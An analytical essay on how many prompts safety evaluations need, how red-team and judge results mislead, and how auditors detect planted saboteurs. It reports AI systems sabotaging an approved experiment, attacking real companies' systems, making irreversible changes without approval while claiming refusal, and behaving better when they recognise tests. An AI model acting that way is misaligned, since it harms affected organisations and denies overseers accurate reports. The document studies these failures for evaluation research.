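This table shows how many prompts a model must pass without failure, according to Kaur. The columns show how often the unsafe model would fail.

| Purpose of the test | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep an unsafe model's chance of passing below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
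| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each time the failure becomes ten times rarer, the test has to be about ten times longer. (Telling two models apart takes more prompts still.)

Which row to use depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. If the regulator starts at even odds that the model is unsafe, it should want evidence that cuts those odds a hundredfold. For a failure that happens once in 100 prompts, that takes 915 prompts, which is easy to run. For one that happens once in 10,000, it takes about 92,000.

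Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent trials. Under that limit, if the unsafe model's failure rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even a perfect score can't halve the odds that the tested model is the unsafe one. For such rare failures, Kaur advises relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

The limit of 100,000 is debatable. It may be too low for short prompts, since the fellows' study of conflicting principles in model specifications generated more than 300,000 scenarios. But tripling the budget only moves the boundary from 1 in 72,000 to about 1 in 216,000. For long tasks, the limit is far too high. The cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models broke into real systems took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work per run, and nobody will repeat one 100,000 times.

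The failure rates in the table are also assumptions. Companies publish few real ones, and the true rates of weapons-related failures are mostly unknown. Kaur is confident that current benchmarks are adequate for failures at 1 in 100 and inadequate at 1 in 10,000, but is not confident in the precise percentages.

### Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve on running prompts and counting failures. Its method adjusts a model's weights until the rare failure becomes common, then counts each of the altered model's outputs in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. This is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the chance of unlikely events. The paper tests the method on events as rare as one in a billion. In the setting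 where results were easiest to verify, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million.

Kaur wrote that a method would move the boundary if the work it required grew more slowly than the rarity of the failure, and this method looks like a start. It has only worked on small models so far, the larger of which has about 2.6 billion parameters. It also needs the model's weights and estimates the failure rate for one fixed prompt at a time. After training, an estimate from 128 samples could be wrong by a factor of about 16. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two similar models.

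Other methods are less demanding. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and repeatedly shifts sampling toward partial answers that seem to be heading for the failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that 1,000 importance samples gave about the same harm rates as 10,000 ordinary samples on most of the harmful requests tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes fitting a line to the ten prompts in a small test that came closest to producing the behavior, then using that line to estimate the worst case among many more prompts. The paper warns that the small test may not contain the extreme cases that matter.

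Methods that start from a fixed prompt can show how often a known situation goes wrong. Somebody still has to think of the situation.

### What a skilled campaign adds

A fixed list of prompts is an inefficient way to find a rare failure, but an expert who reads each answer before choosing the next attack may find it in an afternoon. To cover this case, Kaur replaces the model's failure rate with two probabilities for the whole procedure: that it finds the failure in an unsafe model, and that it finds one in an acceptable model. The second probability is rarely zero, because a good attacker can sometimes make even an acceptable model fail.

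Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1), or 0.11, which cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. With fixed prompts and an unsafe model that fails once in 1,000, it would take roughly 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence.

Another campaign also succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but against 85% of acceptable ones, so the ratio is 0.1 / 0.15, or 0.67. Five separate clean campaigns of this kind cut the odds by a factor of 7.6, less than one clean campaign of the first kind does. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both, a clean result would provide no evidence, however many times the testers repeated the campaign.

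Both teams could truthfully advertise a 90% success rate against unsafe models, so a red team's reputation for breaking models doesn't show how strong the evidence is when it fails to break one. Kaur invented the 90%, 85% and 10% figures to show how the formula behaves. In Gray Swan's hijacking contest, attackers broke every model, so whether a model was broken couldn't separate better models from worse ones, although the share of attacks that succeeded still might.

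The ninefold cut applies to the whole campaign, even if the expert sent a hundred prompts. Each prompt depended on the answers to earlier ones, so they all share the expert's theory about where the model is weak. If the theory is wrong, most of them will miss for the same reason. Treating each prompt as a separate campaign would mean applying the ninefold cut a hundred times, which would amount to certainty from a single campaign. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the framework in their own favor. A second trial requires someone to start again without knowing what happened in the first, ideally a different person with different ideas.

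### Testing the testers

A clean campaign's value as evidence depends on how often that campaign would catch a bad model. Testers can measure this by running the campaign on a positive control, a model known to have the fault they are testing for. Kaur says companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them, and proposes including that rate in a standard reporting template.

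Anthropic has run one such check on its own auditing. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations per audit at its usual settings. Samuel Bowman, who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and he classified all five models correctly.

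The automated auditor on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but the averages and overall summary hid this because all five models misbehaved in various minor ways. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A reader of a system card who sees only average scores is in roughly the same position as the automated auditor, though a saboteur would stand out more among Anthropic's production models because they misbehave less.

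Five models are a small sample. By the same arithmetic as before, three catches out of three are compatible with a true catch rate as low as 37%, and no false alarms in two are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The saboteurs also made no special effort to hide. The experiment is good evidence that the audit can find blatant sabotage, but it doesn't provide a catch rate reliable enough to use in Kaur's formula.

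*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger set of controls. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests, and were trained not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong. With ordinary chat, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the average across all the tools was 22.2%.

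Even if an auditor with a 35.5% catch rate never raised a false alarm, a clean audit would have a likelihood ratio of 0.65. With a 58.0% catch rate, the ratio would be 0.42. Any false alarms would push both ratios closer to 1. AuditBench reports no false-alarm rate because the investigator always had to make ten guesses.

Detection also varied widely between faults, which the averages don't show. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified the fault in 60 of 64 runs on models that withhold information to protect animals, but in only 17 of 64 on models that defer to users who are wrong. In one group, it recognized a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a tool that starts the model's answers for it and tries many variations, it recognized that bias in 15 of 16. Ten clean audits are better evidence than one if each run has a fair chance of finding the fault, but they are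 worth about the same as one if the method can't detect it. A useful control therefore has to have the kind of fault people are worried about.

Controls need testing too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. Each had to show its planted behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing wrong with one of the other six may not have made a mistake.

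The UK AI Security Institute found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.5, but it had no known saboteur for comparison. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the institute's fuller account, reports the same result for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. An AI grader flagged a few conversations, and staff checked a subset of them and judged every one they checked a false alarm. The researchers found it hard to tune the grader without a real case of sabotage, and they acknowledge that they might have missed a model that sabotages only when it is confident of getting away with it. Bowman's success with a similar automated tool suggests that they would probably have noticed crude sabotage. Their detection rate for subtler sabotage is unknown, so no one can tell how strong the clean result is as evidence.

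### Prompts that resemble each other

Kaur's prompt counts depend on every trial being independent, but in most benchmarks the trials aren't. Benchmark makers often write a few dozen templates and vary the wording. A model that resists one version of a trick will probably resist the next, so the second prompt adds less information than the first.

Statisticians correct for this with a "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size. With families of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and AdvBench's 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 153 unrelated ones. Kaur gives the correction as an approximation, but clustering always makes a clean result easier to get by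 luck.

The same problem arises when testers sample several answers to one prompt. In 2023 Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 held-out prompts, or 1.2%. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were bad. The rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience, could be from 0.2% to 1.2%. Kaur still praises part of this disclosure because, of the nine public documents from AI companies that Kaur reviewed, only this one gave an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate.

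Repeated runs are still necessary, because an agent can do a task safely on one run and destructively on another. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, put nine models through 20 simulated office tasks, repeating each at least eight times, and checked the database afterwards for damage. No model caused damage on every run of any task. In one task that required waiting for a board's approval before making an irreversible change, Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead without approval in 5 of 32 runs. A tester who ran that task once would have had an 84% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would have needed 18 runs for a 95% chance of catching the failure.

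Across the 13 harmful combinations of model and task in Khurdi's main development set, a single run missed the damage 80% of the time. The figure was 58% in a smaller set of five that Khurdi held back as a check, but Khurdi describes that set as too small to confirm the first result. A tester with a fixed budget has to divide it between repeating tasks, to see whether each one ever goes wrong, and adding new tasks, to see how many kinds of task go wrong.

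Khurdi also found that models from one family sometimes made the forbidden change while saying they had refused. A grader reading only the conversation would have marked those runs as safe, because the change was visible only in the database. If the scoring method can't detect a failure, a clean result is no evidence that the failure didn't happen, however many trials are run.

### From test prompts to real use

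A bound of 0.57% applies only to prompts like those in the test. A model that misbehaves only in Portuguese will pass an English test of any length. To draw conclusions about real use, a tester needs some reason to think the model behaves the same way there.

Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real messages that people had sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. A collection of attacks should differ from ordinary conversation, because most people who use chatbots aren't attacking them, so the benchmarks may still be close to what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

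A gap in testing mattered in the incidents that Anthropic began disclosing in July 2026. Claude models had been told that they were in a cybersecurity exercise without internet access, but the connection was live, and they attacked real companies' systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic wrote that it had seen no sign of misalignment this severe in its pre-release audits. It had never tested models in an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution.

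Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found four such incidents. Hardly any of those transcripts put a model in a comparable situation, so the implied failure rate of less than one in 100 million is meaningless. When Anthropic simulated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Anthropic cautions that this figure is probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior. Still, a failure that is very rare across all of a model's work can be common in one situation that nobody thought to test.

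Testing a model on real conversations is one way to narrow the gap. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations that OpenAI's users had with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted the direction of error trends 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chats also gave useful predictions, so outsiders could try the method without access to a company's records.

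This addresses the mismatch between test prompts and ordinary use better than any list of attacks does. It still requires large samples, and conversations with an old model won't include things people start doing only when a more capable model exists.

### When testers do find something

Red-teaming can establish that a model is capable of a failure, but not that it is incapable of one. If testers get a model to give working instructions for a weapon and can reproduce the result, the only doubt about the model's capability is whether the testers made a mistake. If their procedure would wrongly report such a failure 2% of the time when the model is incapable of it, a reported failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable by up to 50. A clean test barely changes those odds if the failure is very rare.

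When the question is how often a model fails, a single failure can even count in its favor. Suppose again that unsafe models fail on 1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.5%. In 520 prompts an unsafe model should fail about five times, so a model that fails once is nearly seven times as likely to be acceptable as unsafe, if the two were equally likely beforehand. Kaur emphasizes that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure at this rate, but this is less surprising than it sounds, because both results are evidence of safety. If an unsafe model fails only once in 1,000 prompts, a single failure does count against the model, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result.

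Finding a failure in one model also doesn't show whether its rivals share it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI agent at a research lab objects to an experiment its managers have approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and ten other models never did in 20 runs each.

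The researchers developed the scenario by trying variations on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the results don't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro is the least trustworthy of the twelve. They warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they hadn't found the version that would trigger the behavior. They consider 20 runs enough to show that a behavior recurs but too few to rank models by how often it does. Zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, even in this one scenario.

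## What a fair comparison between two models requires

Red-teamers usually summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that got a model to misbehave. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of models by this rate rest on figures that measure different things, or that measure the right thing badly.

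Chouldechova and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, begin with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. These percentages describe the patients in the trial, but calling the new treatment better is a claim about future patients, and it depends on whether "better" includes side effects and cost. If the researchers had counted two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the old one, the comparison would be invalid no matter how many patients took part. The group thinks red-teamers often make a similar mistake.

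On their account, an attack success rate estimates the probability that an attacker with certain goals and resources gets the model to do a certain kind of harm. Comparing two of these estimates is justified when the probabilities are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and each test measures its probability accurately ("measurement validity"). To meet both conditions, a tester has to write down what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, and what the attacker has to work with, including the number of tries.

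Running an identical test on both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer has trained its new model on the test questions, the new model's score no longer measures the same thing as the old model's. An identical test isn't always necessary either. For example, comparing toxic speech in English and French requires the same definition of toxicity but different prompts.

### How many tries the attacker gets

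The clearest mismatch that Chouldechova and colleagues found is in a paper by Huang and colleagues on jailbreaking Llama 2, an open-weight chat model. Huang's method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an established rival method on 31%. But Huang's method drew 392 answers to each request, eight at each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the rival method got only one answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be.

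When each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A 5% rate on a single try becomes 40% over ten tries and 99% over a hundred.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the Llama experiment to see how much of the 89% came from counting this way. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the rate for at least one success in 49 answers rose as they made the model's output more random. In another experiment, they took 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large study of jailbreaks and sent each one to Llama 2 without a jailbreak 50 times. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The original study had reported 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreaks on that model and much less for many of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures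 are only roughly comparable, but repeating the plain request 50 times seems to have worked about as well as most of the jailbreaks.

These examples compare attacks, but the same arithmetic can make the safer of two models look worse if the attacker gets more tries against it. An attacker who gets a hundred independent tries against a model that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 40% for an attacker who gets ten tries against a model that fails 5% of the time.

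A reader can't calculate a model's failure rate over many tries from its single-try rate, because tries are rarely independent. For example, two models could both fail on 5% of single tries, the first because it fails 5% of the time on every task, and the second because it fails 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. After a hundred tries per task, attackers would have broken the first model on about 99% of tasks and the second on about 50%.

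### Different attacks, settings and versions

The requests in a test have to be harmful, but one of the 160 requests in the jailbreak study asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. One was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. A test built from requests like these penalizes the more helpful model.

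The source of the attacks matters as well. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, took 2,679 of the attacks that had succeeded in Gray Swan's hijacking contest and replayed them against every model. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while those that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. So testers who collect attacks by breaking weak models will make a strong model look almost invulnerable, and testers who develop attacks against one model will tend to exaggerate its weaknesses relative to others.

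The order of the models changed somewhat between the contest and the replay. In the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro was easily the worst, with 8.5% of attacks succeeding against 0.5% for Opus 4.5. In the replay, Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse than Gemini (45%), while Opus 4.5 was still the best at 2.5%. Gemini's contest rate was also much higher because it included tasks in which the agent operates a computer through screenshots, where attackers succeeded 16.2% of the time. Three of the other models couldn't process images and skipped those tasks. Dziemian and colleagues calculate that Gemini would still have come last without them, but by much less.

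The organizers turned off step-by-step reasoning for most models, to be fair to those that lack it, but left it on for three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reasoning probably didn't cause Gemini's bad result, since it seemed to help another model, Kimi K2. When the organizers replayed the attacks on Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

Whether a model uses extended reasoning can greatly change its results. In Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, an automated attacker with 200 tries hijacked the model in 28.6% of computer-use scenarios in its standard mode and in none with extended reasoning. Anthropic's additional safeguards cut the standard-mode rate to 14.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, the rate rose from 85.7% to 92.9% with the safeguards, probably because the test was small. Every 200-try rate in that table is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which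 suggests there were 14 scenarios, so the increase would be a single scenario. With so few scenarios, the zero rate for Opus 4.5 is compatible with attackers being able to hijack it in up to 19% of such scenarios.

Comparing versions of a model is also difficult because testers improve their tools between releases. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) attacked Claude Fable 5 in one round and Fable 5.1 some months later. By then the attacking model was no longer the strongest available, so the researchers replaced it. They acknowledge that they were comparing pairs of attacker and target. If Fable 5.1 had done worse, the cause could have been the new attacker or Fable 5.1 itself.

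### The judge's mistakes

Most large tests use a judge model to decide which attacks succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues give the effect of its errors in one line. If the true success rate is α, the judge reports on average

(hit rate × α) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − α))

A judge's hit rate is the share of successful attacks that it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags. In the paper's example, two models both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. But it flags 60% of the first model's answers and 46% of the second's, because its hit rate and false-alarm rate are 90% and 30% on the first model, and 76% and 16% on the second. A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still show a 14-point difference between them when their true failure rates are the same.

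Current models fail so rarely that false alarms can make up most of the failures a judge reports. Suppose two models fail on 1% and 0.5% of prompts, and the judge catches 90% of real failures but wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses. It will report failure rates of 2.9% and 2.4%, which hides most of the safer model's advantage. If the safer model has an unusual style that leads the judge to wrongly flag 3% of its acceptable responses, its reported failure rate rises to 3.4%, higher than the other model's.

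Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of giving safe answers, which two of their judges often mistook for harmful ones. In the same study, changing the judge reversed the order of two other models. A judge using fixed rules recorded an attack success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge recorded 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet.

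The choice of judge also affects the measured success rate in newer tests. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions, reports an attack success rate of 19.6% when a language model judges the results and 15.4% when a simpler automatic check does.

### Whether judges favor their own family

A judge model from one of the competing companies may unfairly favor its own answers. High marks for those answers don't prove bias, because the answers may deserve them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes this point and proposes comparing the judge's marks with a trusted set of marks for the same answers.

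Most studies that try to separate bias from quality find some bias, but the amount varies widely. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even without knowing who wrote it. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined models that handle both images and text and found favoritism in 9 of the 12 pairings between different Qwen models. Some judges rate their own answers lower than other judges do. In *UDA* (2025), the difference ranged from −38% to +90%.

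Most of this research is about which of two answers is better, which isn't quite the same as whether a model lied or took a dangerous action. The *Alignment Leaderboard*, a website that scores models on 37 behaviors such as sycophancy and power-seeking, provides a more relevant check. Three judge models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each scored about 450 conversations on a five-point scale. The Claude judge rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models, but the other two judges rated them 0.39 points higher. After adjusting for how generous each judge was, the site put the favoritism at 0.01 points.

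That result is reassuring, but it covers only one judge and one set of conversations. In the same check, Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average score of 4.06 and GPT-5.2 gave 3.43, on a scale where 4 is a pass. This is a larger problem, because the choice of judge would change the pass rates considerably even with no favoritism. The Claude judge's overall scores closely tracked those of human raters, but it agreed with them much less on specific signs of failure, which were also rarer.

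When a panel has judges from several companies, as in Anthropic's Petri comparison, their favoritism cancels out among those companies if each judge favors its own model family by the same amount. It doesn't cancel out for a company with no judge on the panel, such as xAI in that comparison. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measures favoritism by model family because a judge barred from scoring its own answers can still favor other models in its family.

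### Numbers from different system cards

All of these problems come together when someone copies figures out of several companies' documents. VentureBeat did this after the release of Opus 4.5, in a table with 16 rows. One row gives success rates for a single attack on coding:

| Model | Rate in the table | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | Attacks on agents that use tools, from a Gray Swan benchmark that isn't about coding |
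| GPT-5 | 89% | Outside firms' attacks on the model before OpenAI patched it |
| o1 | 5% | Single attempts to obtain malicious code |

Taken at face value, the row shows OpenAI's older o1 almost level with Opus 4.5 and much safer than GPT-5. According to the same article, GPT-5's figure fell below 1% within two weeks, so the result also depends on when the test was run. Anthropic did publish a single-try rate for Opus 4.5 on hidden instructions in coding tasks, which was 0.3% with extended reasoning and 0.7% without.

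VentureBeat warned that such figures "are not measuring the same thing", and the article is useful as a list of what each company chose to publish. But people will still compare the figures when they see them in a table, especially if the warning is several paragraphs away.

### The Gray Swan comparison for Claude Opus 4.5

The outside comparison that Anthropic published with Opus 4.5 avoids most of these faults. Shortly after calling the model probably the best aligned from any developer, the launch page described it as harder to trick with prompt injection "than any other frontier model in the industry" and showed a chart. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, wrote out the chart's figures, which are attack success rates for models with reasoning switched on:

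| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

Gray Swan built the benchmark and measured the rates. It took the attacks from its public arena and kept those that had succeeded against several models, which is a sensible way to avoid attacks tuned to one model. The attackers tried to extract confidential information, give the agent a competing goal, and get it to produce prohibited content or take a prohibited action.

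Opus 4.5 leads by a wide margin at every number of tries, but the size of the lead depends on the measure. GPT-5.1 fails 2.7 times as often as Opus 4.5 at one try and 1.4 times as often at a hundred, while the gap in percentage points triples. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro swap ranks between one try and ten. The tries are also far from independent, since Opus 4.5's 4.7% failure rate at one try would have grown to 99% over a hundred independent tries, not 63%.

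The chart covers five models, three of them Anthropic's and none from xAI, Meta, Amazon or any Chinese developer, which is weak support for the phrase "in the industry". The attacks were a fixed set, and Anthropic warns in the same card that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security", because a model may handle known attacks well but fail against new ones. Anthropic had reported results on this benchmark in earlier cards, so it had a reason to improve on this one in particular, though nothing indicates that it trained on the attacks.

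A low attack success rate on a test like this doesn't always mean good judgment. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that an older open-weight OpenAI model followed fewer hidden instructions than GPT-5.2, apparently because the older model could handle less text and missed the instructions. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of only 8.4%, but the share of tasks it completed dropped from 75.0% to 52.6% when attacks were present. Gray Swan's chart doesn't include the share of legitimate tasks each agent finished.

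The comparison is good evidence that Opus 4.5 stuck to its user's wishes under attack better than the leading OpenAI and Google models of the time. It is not evidence about other parts of alignment, such as honesty. Opus 4.5 was also still vulnerable, despite ranking first. Willison responded to the same chart by advising developers to assume that a motivated attacker will get through, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also stressed how often strong attacks still worked.

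### How many prompts it takes

A fair comparison needs enough prompts, even when both models face the same attacks, number of tries, settings and judge. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a model that fails on 1% of prompts from one that fails on 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per model. In a test of that size, the worse model should fail about 37 times and the better one about 18. This gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of finding one when none exists. A tester who hasn't predicted which model is better needs 4,670 prompts per model.

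Existing tests are much smaller. The 520 prompts in AdvBench would reveal this difference about 23% of the time, and the 2,100 prompts in the largest suite that Kaur reviewed would do so 59% of the time. The same formula gives the requirement for other gaps:

| Failure rates of the two models | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | about 340 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 3,679 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | about 37,000 |
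| 1% and 0.9% | about 116,000 |

Giving both models the same prompts can reduce these numbers, because neither model can then get a harder set by chance. In the best case, where every prompt that defeats the better model also defeats the worse one, 3,679 falls to roughly 1,200. Clusters of similar prompts raise the number again.

Published comparisons often use larger samples for some models than for others, without much comment. *INFUSE* reports an attack success rate of 26.3% for GPT-5 over 1,599 runs and 20.2% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 94 runs. Gemini's lower rate could easily be due to chance because it comes from so few runs.

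### Beating every rival

If a developer names its model as the most aligned before testing, the model has to beat every rival. Suppose there are five rivals, each failing twice as often as the model, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting each difference. If the five results were independent, the test would show the model beating all five only 33% of the time. The real figure would be somewhat higher because the model's own result is part of every comparison. Raising the chance of beating all five to 80% would take about 6,700 prompts per model instead of 3,679.

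When the winner is chosen after the results are in, its measured lead is on average too large. If six models each have a true failure rate of 1% and are each tested on 1,000 prompts, the luckiest will fail about 6 times on average and the unluckiest about 14 times. The "winner" will appear 40% better than a typical model and more than twice as good as the worst, although all six are equally good. Real models do differ, but the top scorer has usually had some luck too. Testing it again on new prompts gives a fairer estimate.

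Leaderboards compare every model with every other. The *Alignment Leaderboard* notes that 12 models make 66 pairs. If each comparison has a 5% risk of showing a false difference, about three pairs would seem to differ even if all the models were equal. The site therefore uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of comparisons. This prevents most false differences, but it doesn't shrink the winner's inflated lead.

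A developer announcing its own new model has, in a sense, chosen the model before seeing the results. But if it runs dozens of tests, it can still highlight the ones its model won. Choosing tests after seeing the results inflates the result, just as choosing the model afterwards would.

### When a flawed test is good enough

No existing test fully meets the conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set out. Defenders of shared benchmarks can argue that a flaw changes a ranking only if it affects the models differently, and the judge formula supports this. If the judge has the same hit rate (the share of real failures it catches) and false-alarm rate (the share of harmless answers it flags) on both models, the reported gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the two rates. With rates of 90% and 10%, a true gap of ten points is reported as eight. The ranking stays the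 same as long as the hit rate is higher than the false-alarm rate.

This reply works for tests that are flawed in the same way for every model, but not for figures that measure different things, such as one try against 392. Testers seldom know whether the flaws are the same for every model, but they can ask how uneven the flaws would have to be to produce the result. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, hidden instructions worked 65.0% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 12.5% on Claude Opus 4.6, with both models running in the same agent software. It is hard to believe that a faulty judge created that gap between two equally vulnerable models, because it would have to be wrong about more than a quarter of all runs, always in Claude's favor.

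A comparison is also stronger when tests with different weaknesses agree. Claude models did better than OpenAI's and Google's in Gray Swan's benchmark, in its contest and in the DTap tests. Gray Swan ran two of the three, and Anthropic proposed the contest, so the results aren't fully independent. They are still good evidence that Anthropic's models were the hardest of the three companies' to hijack from late 2025 into the spring of 2026. Google's newer models are now among the most resistant.

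A small lead deserves much less trust than a large one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's open-weight model, Beam, with a dozen others on Reflection's own safety tests. Beam refused an average of 88.9% of harmful requests across 15 categories of harm, the highest score, and Muse Glimmer came second with 85.7%. The judge model used in the tests disagreed with the majority of human raters on 8.5% of the answers they checked, and the report doesn't break down those errors by model. A modest difference in the judge's errors on the two models could therefore account for Beam's lead. Muse Glimmer did better than Beam on biological and nuclear weapons. Excluding adult sexual content, a subject on which companies reasonably set different rules, reduces Beam's lead from 3.3 points to 1.7.

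## Models that recognise the test or cheat on it

A comparison of two models can mislead, even with the same prompts, settings and judge, if one of them behaves differently in tests than in real use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. Recent models often write in their reasoning that a situation looks staged, and some then act more carefully than they otherwise would.

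### How a worse model can get a better score

Suppose model A does something harmful in 2% of real situations and model B in 1%. Assume that both behave perfectly whenever they recognize a test, and behave exactly as they do in real use whenever they don't. The harm rate that a tester measures is then

true harm rate × (1 − share of tests recognized)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 2% | 1% |
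| Share of tests recognized | 90% | 20% |
| Measured harm rate | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Model A looks four times as safe as Model B in testing, although it does harm twice as often. At these harm rates, if B recognizes 20% of tests, A looks safer than B when it recognizes more than 60% of them.

The assumption that models behave perfectly whenever they recognize a test is a strong one. If recognizing a test prevents only half of the harm, A scores 1.1% and B scores 0.9%, which ranks them correctly. In this example, the ranking reverses only if recognition prevents more than 62.5% of the harm. A tester therefore needs to know both how often each model recognizes tests and how much its behavior changes when it does.

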